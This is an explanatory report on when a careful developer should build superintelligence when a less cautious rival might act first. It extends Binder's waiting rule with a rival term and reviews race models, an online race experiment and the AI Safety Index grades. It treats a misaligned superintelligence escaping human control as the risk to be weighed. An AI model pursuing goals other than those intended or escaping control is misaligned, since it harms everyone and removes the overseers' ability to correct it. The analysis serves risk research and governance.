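# The risk that a less cautious developer acts first while a careful one waits

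## What does a careful developer risk by waiting?

Most of the danger from some technologies comes when somebody first builds or deploys them. Advanced AI is the most debated example. If a system far more capable than its makers turns out to have the wrong goals, nobody might be able to correct the mistake. Nuclear weapons, engineered pathogens and heritable changes to the human genome have raised similar problems. Here, *crossing* means building or deploying such a technology.

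A developer that could act today can either go ahead at the technology's current level of risk or wait while researchers find and fix faults, so that the same act is safer next year. Waiting has risks too, including that a less careful developer may act in the meantime.

Axios' *First look* (2026) reported that in July 2026 the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit research group, called for delaying superintelligence (AI that greatly exceeds human ability) until 2040. The group's researchers think a slower pace would let the world prepare for superintelligence, which they do not think anyone can prevent for good.

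The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, compares the decision about when to develop superintelligence to that of a patient with severe heart disease. Without an operation, the patient faces a small daily risk of death that accumulates over time. The operation could kill the patient at once, but success would bring many more years of life, and a more skilful surgeon may become available later. Bostrom prefers this analogy to the more common one of Russian roulette, in which declining to play carries no risk. However, the heart patient faces no equivalent of the risk that a less cautious developer will act while a careful one waits.

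### Step risk and state risk

The operation represents a *step risk*, the one-time chance of catastrophe when the world moves to a new technology. The disease represents a *state risk*, which builds up for as long as the world stays in its present condition. *State vs. step risk*, an entry in the Effective Altruism Forum's wiki, credits the distinction to Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, though it notes some earlier uses. Toby Ord calls step risk "transition risk" in *The Precipice* (2020).

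The entry's example of a state risk is an asteroid strike. If nobody can deflect it, an asteroid of a given size is more likely to hit the Earth by 2030 than by 2029, because there is one more year in which it could happen. That is a reason to leave the dangerous state soon. A step risk gives no such reason to hurry, since the danger does not generally depend on how long the transition takes. Whether to postpone the step depends on whether anything makes it safer in the meantime.

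Natural dangers tend to be state risks and human-made ones step risks, but there are exceptions. A standing nuclear arsenal is human-made, but it is a state risk because it threatens the world year after year, much as asteroids do.

The usual measure of a state risk is its *hazard rate*, the chance per year that the event happens, given that it has not happened yet. At a hazard rate of 5% a year, the world has a 95% chance of getting through each year it reaches, and so about a 60% chance of getting through ten. The accumulated risk over those ten years is about 40%, less than the 50% that adding the yearly rates would give, because each year's rate applies only if the event has not already happened. Over the fourteen years from 2026 to 2040, the same rate gives a risk of about 51%, while a rate of 0.1% a year gives only 1.4%. When several hazards are small and independent, their rates can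 be added together, and the total is the *background hazard*, the risk that each year of waiting carries.

### How long to wait

A model that Binder published in 2021 turns this into a rule. Bostrom calls it minimalist, and its assumptions are severe. It assumes that the developer can build a superintelligent system at any time. Humanity achieves its full potential if the system is aligned, meaning that it pursues the goals people want it to pursue, and dies out if it is misaligned. Nothing else counts, so the model leaves out how good or bad life is before the system is built, and any outcome worse than extinction.

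The chance of a good outcome is then the chance that humanity survives until the crossing, multiplied by the chance that the crossing succeeds. Waiting lowers the first number and raises the second. Write *p* for the chance that a crossing made now would succeed, *p′* for the yearly rate at which safety work raises that chance, and *λ* for the background hazard. The developer should keep waiting as long as

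*p′ / p > λ*

that is, as long as the proportional gain in the chance of success exceeds the background hazard.

Suppose the step risk starts at 20% and safety work removes a tenth of the remaining risk each year. One year of waiting cuts the risk to 18% and raises the chance of success from 80% to 82%, a proportional gain of 2.5%. That far outweighs a background hazard of 0.1% a year. Once the step risk is down to 1%, another year cuts it to 0.9% and raises the chance of success by only about 0.1%, which the background hazard cancels out. Binder's own example also uses a 10% annual fall in step risk and a 0.1% background hazard, and he concludes that waiting is worthwhile until the step risk falls to about 1%.

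Starting from a 20% risk, getting there takes roughly 28 years. The background hazard over that time is a little under 3% in total. The overall chance of a good outcome is about 96%, compared with 80% for crossing at once, so on these numbers waiting is much better. Binder drew a less comfortable lesson from the model and was surprised at how easily a risk of a few percent could be a rational gamble for humanity.

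The rule also implies that the risk of taking the step cannot justify waiting forever unless failure is certain, provided the background hazard never drops below some level above zero. Such a hazard eventually destroys everyone, so any chance of escaping it is better than waiting forever. But the rule can still allow a long wait, up to almost 700 years if the step has an even chance of success today and the hazard is 0.1% a year.

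The background hazard, *λ*, affects the answer most. If the step risk falls at a yearly rate *a*, the acceptable step risk is *λ / (λ + a)*. When *a* is 10%, a hazard of 1% a year makes a step risk of about 9% acceptable. A hazard of 5% a year raises the acceptable risk to 33%, so the developer who started at 20% should not wait at all.

People who agree on all the facts can still disagree about the right value of *λ* because they may care about different losses. Binder's rate covers only human extinction. Bostrom counts losses to people now alive, including ordinary deaths, and leaves out future generations. He assumes that the average person has 40 years left, which makes the hazard 2.5% a year, and that a successful superintelligence would raise life expectancy to about 1,400 years. With safety progress of 10% a year, his formula gives an acceptable risk of about 19%, and the whole difference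 between that and 1% comes from which losses are counted.

His version also shows that very fast and very slow safety progress both favour an early launch, which the simple rule hides. Fast progress means the work is soon done, and slow progress means waiting improves safety so little that it isn't worth the delay. The longest waits are justified when progress is between these extremes.

Governments and companies may use another value of *λ*. A government that fears nuclear attack cares about its own survival, and it faces a higher hazard than humanity does, since a war could destroy the country without destroying the species. If it puts that hazard at 1% a year, it will act once the step risk falls to 9%, although humanity as a whole would do better to wait until it falls to 1%. Binder points out that publishing a safety technique could therefore raise the total danger. If the technique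 cuts the step risk from 12% to 8%, the self-interested government will act, even though the risk is still well above the level at which anyone should.

### What can end the wait

The oldest background risks are natural ones, such as asteroids, supervolcanoes and pandemics, which humanity has faced throughout its history. In an interview with Andy Fitch, Ord says that the atomic bomb first raised the risk humanity poses to itself above the natural risk. To the human-made risks he adds climate change and, over the coming century, engineered pandemics. Some conditions matter mainly because they make other disasters more likely. His main example is war between great powers, and he guesses that ruling it out would remove perhaps a tenth of the existential risk of the next hundred years.

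Death rates may change while a developer waits. Bostrom expects that if they change sharply around the time very advanced AI becomes possible, they are more likely to rise than fall. For instance, AI systems short of superintelligence might give more people the ability to make biological weapons, while new medicines would still need years of clinical trials. A developer that stops just before the dangerous step may therefore be waiting in a more dangerous world than the one in which it started.

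Advanced AI could also remove some of these hazards, which is why crossing has any appeal in a model that counts only survival. *Differential technological development*, an earlier essay on the same trade-off, applied a simple model to a survey of participants at a 2008 conference on global catastrophic risk. It interpreted the answers to mean that speeding up advanced AI could easily reduce net exposure to the most extreme catastrophes, because the world would spend less time at risk from other causes.

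Bostrom's 2014 book took the opposite view. According to *Superintelligence 27*, notes for an online reading group on the book, he judged the state risks of the world before AI to be low compared with the step risk of AI itself. The notes also record an objection from Kenzi Amodei. Nobody has seen a sign of another civilisation among the roughly 10²² stars we can detect, so something must stop civilisations from arising or spreading around nearly all of them. Hostile AI is unlikely to be that obstacle, because an AI that colonised space would be as visible as the civilisation that built it. If the obstacle lies ahead of us, it is therefore more likely to be some other danger, perhaps one nobody has thought of, that strikes before AI arrives. This is a long chain of reasoning from a single observation, and the obstacle may just as well lie behind us, for example in the origin of life.

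The last way the wait can end is for another developer to cross. Binder's model has no separate term for this. His *λ* is a rate of extinction, whereas a rival's crossing takes the decision out of the careful developer's hands but may go well. If there is a 5% chance each year that somebody else crosses, putting 5% into the formula would wrongly assume that every such crossing kills everyone, but leaving it out would also be a mistake. How much the rival adds to the risk of waiting depends on both how likely it is to cross and how much more dangerous its version would be, so the model needs a separate term for it.

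### Who else might cross

The historian Niall Ferguson (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*, describes two barely controlled AI races, one between a handful of companies and the other between two superpowers. These races include the careful developer's most obvious rivals. A competing company sells to the same customers and gains whenever the careful developer pauses. A rival state is beyond the reach of the careful developer's own regulators and may want the technology for reasons that have little to do with profit.

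If a company or state runs a project in secret, a careful developer cannot see how far it has got and so cannot tell how much time is left. Bostrom notes that a pause could backfire because work may go underground, or move to less scrupulous developers and less cooperative states. A pause that exempts national security could shift work from civilian laboratories to military ones, with less openness and perhaps less competent safety work.

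Another risk is *defection*, in which a party to a pause breaks it. Bostrom describes this as a prisoner's dilemma. Every party may prefer that all of them stop rather than none, but each may gain by quietly continuing, whatever the others do.

Which of these rivals a developer has to worry about depends on the kind of delay.

| Kind of delay | Who can still cross |
| --- | --- |
| One developer holds back by choice | Every other company and state, openly or in secret |
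| One government imposes a moratorium | Foreign companies and states; its own military, if the rules exempt it |
| States agree to stop, with weak enforcement | States that refuse to join; signatories that defect |
| States enforce a ban worldwide | Nobody, for as long as enforcement holds |

The top row shows the usual position of a careful company, whose promise binds only itself. Bostrom still finds this kind of pause relatively attractive when the developer is ahead, because it can use some of its lead for extra precautions without any new system of control. The pause also ends once a competitor catches up, and Bostrom estimates that any current lead is a few months.

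A tightly enforced worldwide ban removes that deadline, and a developer that waits under one has much less to fear from rivals. But the ban works only if somebody has the power to stop every developer, and Bostrom warns that the enforcement system could gradually become a global totalitarian one. He also warns that a temporary halt could become permanent, because development would not be continuing anywhere else.

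## How does a rival change the best time to act?

If a rival acts first, the world takes the rival's gamble instead of the careful developer's, so the loss from waiting is the difference in value between the two gambles. The derivation below adds this loss to Binder's model. This extension is original to this report, although economists began treating rivals in a similar way in the 1970s.

### The rival term

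From here on, *p* is the developer's own step risk; in the earlier rule, it was the developer's chance of success. The rival's step risk is *q*. The yearly hazard from everything except the rival is *b*. The rival rate, *δ*, is the yearly rate at which some other developer crosses first.

Suppose the developer could cross today but is considering waiting until tomorrow. Most likely, the only change overnight is a little more safety work, so the developer crosses at a slightly lower risk. The yearly rate of that gain is *−p′*, the speed at which the developer's step risk is falling.

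Some other disaster may strike while the developer waits, though, eliminating its chance of success, *1 − p*. If such disasters happen at rate *b*, the expected loss per unit of time is *b(1 − p)*. The rival may also act first, which would lower the world's chance of success from *1 − p* to *1 − q*, a loss of *q − p*. If this happens at rate *δ*, the expected loss per unit of time is *δ(q − p)*.

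The best moment to cross comes when the gain from another day only just covers these losses:

*−p′ = b(1 − p) + δ(q − p)*

Until then, the left side is larger and the developer should wait. Without a rival, the last term disappears and the condition becomes the earlier rule, written with different symbols.

That last term is the *rival term*, and *q − p* is the *excess risk*. The rival rate is always multiplied by the excess risk, so a rival that will almost certainly cross within the year adds nothing to the cost of waiting if its version would be exactly as safe as the developer's own on the day it crosses. A rival with a small chance of crossing can still matter if its version would be very dangerous. If the rival's version would be safer, the term is negative and favors waiting, because the developer would do better to let the rival go first. With several rivals, each adds its own rate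 times its own excess risk.

### Some worked cases

To get dates out of the rule, suppose the developer's step risk falls at a continuous rate *r*, so that *−p′ = rp*, while the rival's stays fixed. Rearranging gives the step risk at which to cross:

*p = (b + δq) / (r + b + δ)*

In the cases below, the developer's risk starts at 25% and falls by about 9.5% a year (*r* = 0.1). Other hazards total 0.1% a year. A rival, if there is one, crosses at a rate of 0.2 a year, or after five years on average. The last column shows the overall chance of a good outcome under the best plan.

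| The rival's step risk | Cross when own risk reaches | Planned wait | Chance of a good outcome |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No rival | 1% | 32 years | 96% |
| Fixed at 30% | 20% | 2 years | 76% |
| Always equal to the developer's | 1% | 32 years | 83% |
| Always 1.4 times the developer's | 5% | 17 years | 76% |
| Always 1.5 times the developer's | 25% | None | 75% |

A rival with a fixed risk of 30% cuts the wait from about 32 years to about two. At the start, safety work lowers the developer's risk by 2.5 percentage points a year. The chance of being overtaken adds only 1 point a year, because the rival's version is 5 points more dangerous and the rival rate is 0.2. As the developer gets safer, that gap widens and being overtaken adds more risk, so the developer's own progress helps end the wait. After two years, the developer's risk is down to about 20% and the gap is almost 10 points.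 The chance of being overtaken then adds about 2 points a year, roughly as much as safety work removes.

Missing the best date by a little hardly matters here, since crossing at once gives a 75% chance of a good outcome and waiting two years, the best choice, gives 76%. Ignoring the rival is worse. If the developer kept to its 32-year plan, the rival would almost certainly cross first, and the chance of a good outcome would be about 70%, the rival's own chance of success. But most of the loss comes from the rival's existence, which lowers the best achievable chance from 96% to 76%.

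If the rival is always exactly as safe as the developer, the rival term vanishes and the developer plans to wait 32 years, just as it would without a rival. The rival crosses first in about 99% of cases, so the developer rarely finishes that wait. Hurrying would not help, because on any given day the developer's crossing is just as dangerous as the rival's. Both are getting safer over time, so the only useful thing the developer can do is avoid making the first crossing happen sooner.

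A rival that is always 1.5 times as risky as the developer has an excess risk equal to half the developer's own. Multiplying this by 0.2 gives a tenth of the developer's risk per year, which is exactly what safety work removes. The two amounts cancel out, so the other hazards of waiting mean the developer should act at once.

This last answer depends heavily on how risky the rival is, which nobody can estimate precisely. A small change in that estimate moves the best date by many years but barely changes the chance of a good outcome. If the rival is 1.4 times as risky, the best plan is to wait nearly 17 years, yet that plan raises the chance of a good outcome by only about one percentage point, because the rival will probably act long before then.

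The best time to cross also depends on how soon the rival is likely to cross. With the rival's risk back at 30% and its rate of crossing at 5% a year, the developer should wait between eight and nine years, until its own risk is about 11%. If the same 5% were counted as background hazard instead, the developer should cross immediately. Crossing immediately is also best if the rival's average time to crossing is below about two years.

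### A constant rate and a known lead

In all these cases, the rival crosses at a constant rate, so the process is what statisticians call memoryless. If the rival has not crossed after three years, the developer still expects it to take another five, as at the start. In *Rivalry and the Timing of Innovation*, Fethke and Birch (1982) observed that research on the timing of innovation usually assumed a constant rate, and they offered an alternative for a large number of rivals.

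The assumption is convenient, but it describes a developer that has no idea how far along its rival is. A developer with a lead knows more. For example, if the nearest follower needs six months to reach the leader's present capability and cannot cross before then, the rival rate is zero for six months and then jumps.

If the rival instead crosses at a constant rate of 2 a year, its average time to crossing is also six months. With *q* at 30%, the formula gives an acceptable step risk of 28.6%. The developer's risk starts at 25%, already below that, so it should cross at once. The rival has a 15% chance of crossing within the first month and a 63% chance within six. Waiting six months anyway would lower the chance of a good outcome from 75% to 72%.

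If the same developer knows that its rival is six months behind, it should wait almost six months and act just before the rival catches up. This raises the chance of a good outcome to 76%. The developer should act today when facing the other rival, even though both rivals take six months on average and both would run a 30% risk.

Most real leads fall in between, because the leader can only estimate them. The rule still works when the rival rate changes, because it compares each day's gain and loss using that day's rate. Towards the end of the six months, another month of safety work takes about 0.2 points off the developer's risk, while being overtaken would add about 6 points. Waiting another month is worthwhile only if the rival has less than about a 3% chance of crossing in that time.

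That test is hard to meet. Suppose the leader thinks the follower will cross between four and eight months from now, with every date equally likely. The chance that the follower crosses during the fifth month is 25%, so the leader should act at four months, even though its best guess for the follower's crossing is six. The leader can use only the part of its lead that it is nearly sure of having.

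A leader can also underestimate how much time it has. A follower that catches up does not have to act immediately, and it may stop to do its own safety work first.

### Burning a lead

Bostrom describes a frontrunner that uses its lead to take extra precautions as "burning" that lead. He thinks that if the case for more caution is very clear, the competitor that catches up might also agree to halt, extending the pause until more competitors reach the same level.

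The value of a lead depends on how fast safety improves while the leader waits. At the rate in the examples above, waiting six months lowers the step risk from 25% to 23.8%, a small reduction for giving up an entire lead. If the risk halves every year, the same wait lowers it to 17.7%.

Bostrom argues that safety research is likely to progress faster once a dangerous system exists. Until then, researchers have to work on weaker systems and on theory. Afterwards, they can study the system itself, test it under controlled conditions and perhaps use it to help with the research. He calls this burst of progress a "safety windfall". In his model, the fastest phase lasts for weeks or months and another fast phase lasts about a year. Progress then falls back to its earlier pace and eventually becomes very slow. These phases are assumptions, and nobody has yet had a superintelligent system to test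 them on.

If he is right, a leader should keep its lead until the system exists and use it then. In several of his scenarios, the best plan is to speed up the work before that point so as to pause after it. But his timing calculations do not include a rival, so they leave out the possibility that hurrying makes competitors hurry too.

Faster safety progress also justifies a greater risk of being overtaken. If the step risk halves every year, then near the end of the six months, waiting another month removes about 1 point of risk, while being overtaken would add about 12, so the leader can tolerate about an 8% chance of the rival crossing in that month. Even against the memoryless rival, which takes six months on average to cross, the leader should now wait about two months instead of crossing at once.

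The leader can also use the time to learn how safe its system is. In one of Bostrom's models, developers run a new safety test each time their work has cut the underlying risk by a fifth. They use the results to decide whether to launch or keep working, so they wait longer to launch a system that keeps failing. At the slow rate of progress, the next test is more than two years away, and a six-month lead would run out first. If the risk halves every year, the next test is about four months away.

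### Rivals in the economics of innovation

Economists have studied a commercial version of this problem for decades. In *Timing of innovations under rivalry*, Kamien and Schwartz (1972) analyzed a firm that might lose its market to a competitor that invents first. They assumed that the firm knew what it would cost to finish by any given date, and that faster development cost more.

Kamien and Schwartz (1974), in *Risky R & D with Rivalry*, added uncertainty about how much work the invention would take. They derived an "entry rate", the hazard rate of a rival's success, from the firm's single estimate of when any rival might succeed. The firm cannot influence this rate, which never falls over time. The entry rate plays the same part as *δ*.

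The main difference is how much is lost when a rival goes first. A firm in the 1974 model loses the entire reward, while a careful developer loses only the excess risk. The two problems become alike when a rival's crossing is certain to be catastrophic, because the developer then also loses everything it hoped for.

In Kamien and Schwartz's model, rivalry did not always make the firm hurry, and could deter it from starting the project at all by lowering the expected reward. If the firm did start, rivalry might reduce its early spending and increase its later spending, although Kamien and Schwartz could not establish whether this pattern would occur.

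Weeds's *Strategic Delay in a Real Options Model of R&D Competition* separates two effects of a rival. The chance of losing the race makes an investment worth less, which is a reason to invest later or not at all, but it also makes the option of waiting worth less, which is a reason to invest sooner. The model of the careful developer's decision includes no development cost to recover, so a more dangerous rival can only shorten the developer's wait.

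*Information Acquisition and Innovation under Competitive Pressure* (Barbos, 2010) comes closer to the developer's choice, because its firms learn more about whether a project will work by waiting. When competition is weak, firms lose more by waiting as it increases, so they invest earlier in riskier projects. When competition is already strong, further increases lead firms to take up a smaller share of projects, because there is hardly any profit left to win. A firm in the model, much like a developer that suspects secret projects, also does not know when others learned of the same invention. The wider the range of possible dates, the more likely the firm thinks it is that another has already started, and where competition is weak this makes it invest even earlier.

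In these models the firm has to forecast its rival's behaviour. In *A Dynamic Game of R and D*, Reinganum (1982) let every firm choose its effort based on what the others would do. With perfect patent protection, more rivals meant more effort from each firm. When imitators also earned something, more rivals could mean less effort from each firm, and a larger reward for imitators slowed the race. The rival term is similar in that a developer has less reason to hurry when it loses less by coming second.

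### Races where waiting allows learning

None of these firms risks a disaster that would also hurt its competitors. *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a preliminary draft by Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022), makes that risk central to a race between two states. In each period, a state can use the technology or wait to understand it better. If it uses the technology, it can choose the most powerful version it can build or a weaker version that is safer because the state understands it better. A state has a better chance of winning with the more powerful version, but it also runs a greater risk of a disaster, which would hurt its rival as well. Each state has some chance of learning more every period, so the laggard may catch up. A state that reaches the highest level of knowledge can use the technology with no risk of disaster.

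In this model, each state loses 1 if there is a disaster, nothing if it wins, and between 0 and 1 if the other state wins. Stafford and colleagues call this last amount enmity. When enmity is moderate, or the laggard is too far behind to have much chance of winning, the laggard leaves the risky technology alone unless it catches up. When enmity is high and the laggard is fairly capable, it cuts corners because that is its only chance of winning. In that case, the danger falls if the laggard catches up.

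This gives the leader a second motive for acting early. It may want both to win and to prevent a disaster that the laggard's corner-cutting would cause. The rival term reflects the second motive. The value of *q* is also not fixed for a given rival, since the same state might take more risk when it is behind than when it is level.

Safety research can backfire in this model, as it could when Binder's self-interested government learned a new safety technique. In one example with fairly low enmity, both states always use their most powerful version if the chance of disaster from each use is below about 17%. Between about 17% and 20%, the laggard can be willing to hold back, and above about 20% the leader can be too. Research that cut the risk from 21% to 16% could therefore make the race more dangerous. Further improvements would reduce the danger, because the states would have no riskier version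 to switch to.

Enmity also increases the harm the developer expects from a rival's crossing. Suppose the developer counts a rival's success as 30% as bad as a catastrophe. If the rival's step risk is 30%, its crossing is as bad, in expectation, as a 51% chance of catastrophe. The developer should then cross at once rather than wait two years as in the earlier example. It should do so even if the rival is just as safe as it is, because it now counts the rival's success as a harm too.

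*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan, 2025) models an extreme case of this, in which two players race to deploy artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do all human cognitive work. If either player's system goes wrong, both suffer the same loss. The loss therefore cancels out of each player's choice between deploying and waiting, just as the rival term vanishes when both developers are equally safe. The choice then depends on a prize that goes almost entirely to whoever deploys first, so the players may deploy even when the expected result is negative.

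Tan finds that a worse catastrophe does not deter two rival developers from deploying, and that it widens the range of conditions in which they deploy at a loss. This assumes that second place is worth almost nothing and that the catastrophe would harm both developers equally whoever goes first, so the risk cancels out of their decisions. The risk also cancels out for a developer with no interest in the prize, but that developer would wait. If one developer's version is safer than the other's, the risks no longer cancel, and the extra risk of the less safe version affects the decision.

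### What the rule leaves out

The rule assumes that the developer's choice does not affect *δ* or *q*. In practice, a rival may slow down when the leader does, or take the chance to speed up. If the leader's restraint halved the rival rate in the main example, from 20% to 10% a year, the best wait would grow from about two years to almost five. *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models firms that can adjust their speed as they observe each other's progress.

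The rule also uses one number for every bad outcome. Extinction counts the same as a disaster from which the world could recover, and a rival's success counts the same as the developer's own. Someone who fears living under a rival government's AI could raise *q* to reflect that, as in the enmity example. But *q* would then mix a forecast about safety with a judgement about who should hold power, so two people could agree on every technical fact and still disagree about the value of *q*.

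Finally, the rule assumes that the first successful crossing ends the danger. Binder's model also assumes this, and in the race between two states a win ends the game. If a rival can still cross afterwards, going first adds the developer's risk to the rival's. With step risks of 25% for the developer and 30% for the rival, and no protection from the first crossing, the chance that both crossings go well is about 53%. If only the rival crossed, the chance of success would be 70%. The case for acting before a less careful rival therefore depends on what a successful developer could do to stop the rival's version from causing a catastrophe.

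## How much more dangerous would a rival's version be?

People who argue for hurrying usually assume that a rival's version would be much more dangerous than the careful developer's own. Nobody can measure this difference, the excess risk, directly, because nobody has built a superintelligent system. The evidence consists of theoretical reasons to expect excess risk, an experiment, and comparisons of how developers behave today.

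If a rival acts too early with a version no worse than the careful developer's, that raises the rival rate but not the excess risk. Several of the usual arguments about reckless rivals are mostly about acting too early.

### The most optimistic developer goes first

Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, consider a group whose members can each take an action that affects everybody. All of them want what is best for everyone, but each relies on their own judgement, which may be wrong. The action happens if even one of them thinks it is a good idea, so the outcome depends on the most favourable estimate rather than the average. The paper calls this the *unilateralist's curse*. One of its examples is the introduction of wild rabbits to Australia, which many people could have carried out in the mid-nineteenth century. In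 1859 a grazier named Thomas Austin did so, expecting little harm, and rabbits went on to destroy large areas of farmland.

In the model, each of *N* people estimates the action's value with some random error. If the action is harmful and each person has a chance *m* of mistaking it for a good one, the chance that at least one of them goes ahead is 1 − (1 − *m*)^*N*.

The same reasoning applies to step risks. Suppose several developers could each cross today at a true risk of 25%, and each would do so if it believed the risk was below 15%. Their estimates are normally distributed around the true risk, with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points. A single developer has a 16% chance of crossing by mistake. With five developers, the chance that at least one does is 58%, and with ten it is 82%. The lowest of five estimates will be about 13% on average.

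Nobody in this example is selfish or careless, and most of the developers correctly hold back. All five versions are equally dangerous under the model's assumption that the result does not depend on who acts. A careful developer that crossed first to forestall the optimist would run the same 25% risk. The curse alone therefore raises the rival rate but does not add to the excess risk.

Optimism adds some risk if optimists also do less safety work. Suppose the careful developer's risk falls at the earlier rate of 0.1 a year, while a rival that thinks the danger is half as great makes half the effort, and its risk falls at 0.05. If both start at 25%, then after five years the careful developer is at about 15% and the rival at about 19%. That 4-point gap is plausible, but it depends on how strongly a developer's beliefs affect its precautions, which the theory doesn't quantify.

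The errors may also be less independent than they are in the model. Developers read much of the same research and test similar systems, so they may all be too optimistic at once. If they all made exactly the same error, five developers would be no more likely to cross by mistake than one, and the careful developer would be as wrong as the others.

Bostrom and colleagues show that people who know about the curse can correct for it without talking to each other. Each person asks how good the action would be if their own estimate were the most favourable in the group, and demands stronger evidence before acting. In an example where the true values and the errors both have a standard deviation of 1, each person does best to act only if they estimate the action's value to be above 0.54 in a group of two, or above 1 in a group of four. A careful developer considering acting first should make the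 same correction, since its own estimate may be the most favourable.

A critical essay, *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, points out that the 2016 paper concedes that history does not clearly support its advice against acting alone. That is a fair objection to a general rule, but history offers less reassurance about a step that might kill everyone, because the record can only include mistakes that somebody survived.

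### Cutting corners to win

A developer can also judge the danger correctly and accept it to win. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models *n* teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and *μ* and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and causes a disaster otherwise.

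Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and another team's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is enmity, as in the later race model by Stafford and colleagues. When *μ* is large, skill mostly decides the race, so a team gains little by skimping on safety.

Take the case in which no team knows how capable anyone is, itself included. If a team lowers its safety level by a small amount, its chance of winning rises by that amount divided by *μ*, and winning instead of losing is worth *s* times *e*. Against that, its AI becomes more dangerous in the one case in *n* where it would have won anyway. The gain and the loss balance at

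*s = μ / (en)*

or at full safety if the formula gives more than 1. More teams and more enmity both lower the safety level that each team chooses. The results below come from the model's formulas, with *μ* at 2 and enmity at 1, so that each team thinks another's success is as bad as a disaster.

| What teams know about capability | Chance of disaster, two teams | Chance of disaster, five teams |
| --- | --- | --- |
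| Nothing | 0% | 60% |
| Their own only | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's | 42% | 67% |

Less enmity helps. At *e* = 0.5, the chance of disaster with five teams and full information falls from 67% to 45%.

Adding teams can make disaster less likely. When each team knows only its own capability, the weak teams are the ones that cut corners on safety, and the winner is less likely to be weak when there are more teams. With *μ* at 5 and enmity at 0.5, going from two teams to five lowers the chance of disaster from 3% to a little over 1%.

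The finding that information is dangerous also has an exception. In a later model, *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, developers that learn their capabilities are far apart compete less, while those that learn they are close may cut corners to win. Publishing measured leads could therefore reduce competition in some races but make close ones more dangerous.

How much of this danger is excess risk depends on the same assumptions about information. When no team has any information, all teams choose the same safety level, so five teams face a 60% chance of disaster even though none is more dangerous than the others. The race has made every team reckless, and a team doesn't reduce the risk by finishing before its rivals.

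When teams know their own capability, the weaker team's version is riskier. In the two-team case from the table, a team with a capability of 1.5 chooses a safety level of 0.75, which gives a step risk of 25%. A team with a capability of 0.5 chooses a safety level of 0.25, which gives a step risk of 75%. The stronger team always wins in this model, so the weaker team's version never comes into use. But if the stronger team stepped aside and the weaker team still believed it was racing, the world would face three times the risk. This is probably the best theoretical case for a large excess risk.

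Fear can have a similar effect to ambition. The government in the earlier example, which feared for its own survival, would cross sooner than is best for humanity. Its version would carry excess risk only if the government had also fallen behind on safety work, as it might if it thought each month of delay left it exposed to attack.

### What people did in an experimental race

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) studies how people behave when they can trade safety for speed. The experiment recruited 471 people online, and the main analysis covers 2,888 decisions by 338 of them, in 172 pairs.

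The two players in each pair acted as companies racing to develop a technology. In every round, each chose Safe, which moved it forward one step, or Unsafe, which moved it one and a half steps and also paid more at once. The race lasted at least five rounds, and from then on had a 20% chance of ending after each one. Whoever had gone further won 100 units, worth £2, while a single round paid at most 2.4 units. The winner could then suffer a setback and lose everything it had earned in the race. The chance of a setback was the share of rounds in which the winner had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group.

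Players chose Unsafe 64% of the time when the maximum was 10%, and about 56% in each of the 60% and 90% groups. Before collecting the data, Fernández Domingos and Han had predicted that people would be more careful at 90% than at 60%, and that a separate test of their taste for gambles would predict their choices, but neither prediction held. The other results come from unplanned analyses, so they need confirmation.

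The clearest of these is that players tended to copy their opponents' choices. A player's odds of choosing Unsafe were about 2.4 times as high if the opponent had just chosen it, enough to raise a 50% chance to 70%. A second analysis, which accounted for some pairs being more reckless throughout, gave a smaller effect that narrowly missed statistical significance (*p* = 0.057).

The evidence about falling behind is weaker than the title suggests. In one version of the analysis, when both players had just chosen Safe, each extra step of lead was associated with about a quarter lower odds of choosing Unsafe (*p* = 0.048). This effect was no longer significant when the analysis left out players' first-round choices. Among players who had just chosen Unsafe against a Safe opponent, the estimate instead links a bigger lead to more risk-taking.

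The experiment also differs from the careful developer's problem in important ways. A setback hurt only the winner, so nobody had to weigh the risk of a disaster that would harm both sides. Every player had a rival, so there is no way to tell how people would have behaved without one. People playing for a few pounds may also behave differently from companies and governments.

If the result about following opponents does carry over, it complicates the argument about excess risk. Two developers that copy each other's shortcuts both become more dangerous, but the gap in risk between them shrinks.

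### How far apart are today's developers?

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) directly compares current practice at nine AI companies. The institute, a nonprofit that campaigns to reduce large-scale risks, asked seven researchers and governance experts to grade the companies from 0 (F) to 4.3 (A+) on evidence up to 3 June 2026. "Existential safety" covers a company's strategy for keeping very capable AI under control, its internal monitoring, and its safety research.

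| Company | Overall | Safety framework | Existential safety |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic | C+ (2.66) | B- | D+ |
| OpenAI | C (2.28) | C+ | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | C (2.01) | C | D |
| Meta | D+ (1.32) | C- | F |
| Z.ai | D- (0.88) | D- | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- (0.87) | D- | F |
| xAI | F (0.65) | D | F |
| DeepSeek | F (0.47) | F | F |
| Mistral | F (0.33) | F | F |

The top three companies' grades are close, especially in the category most directly related to step risk. If one of them is the careful developer and another is the rival, these grades give little reason to expect a large gap between them. The reviewers found weak points in all three. At OpenAI, for instance, leadership can override the company's safety advisory group, and at Google DeepMind it is unclear which body could halt a deployment over senior executives' objections.

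The gap is wider if the rival is one of the lowest-ranked companies. The Future of Life Institute found no evidence of a meaningful safety team at xAI and no published safety framework at Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud or DeepSeek. The excess risk a careful company faces therefore depends heavily on which competitor is likely to act next.

However, no formula converts a grade into a step risk. The overall grades also reflect things like watermarking, user privacy and military work, which have little to do with whether a superintelligent system would escape control. Some companies' low grades may be partly due to not answering the institute's survey. NDTV's *Global AI Firms Lag On Safety Measures, Report Warns* reports that Mistral, Alibaba, xAI and DeepSeek did not answer it, and that Mistral said the framework did not suit its way of developing models. The index also doesn't cover secret state projects,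 which may be the rivals a careful developer knows least about.

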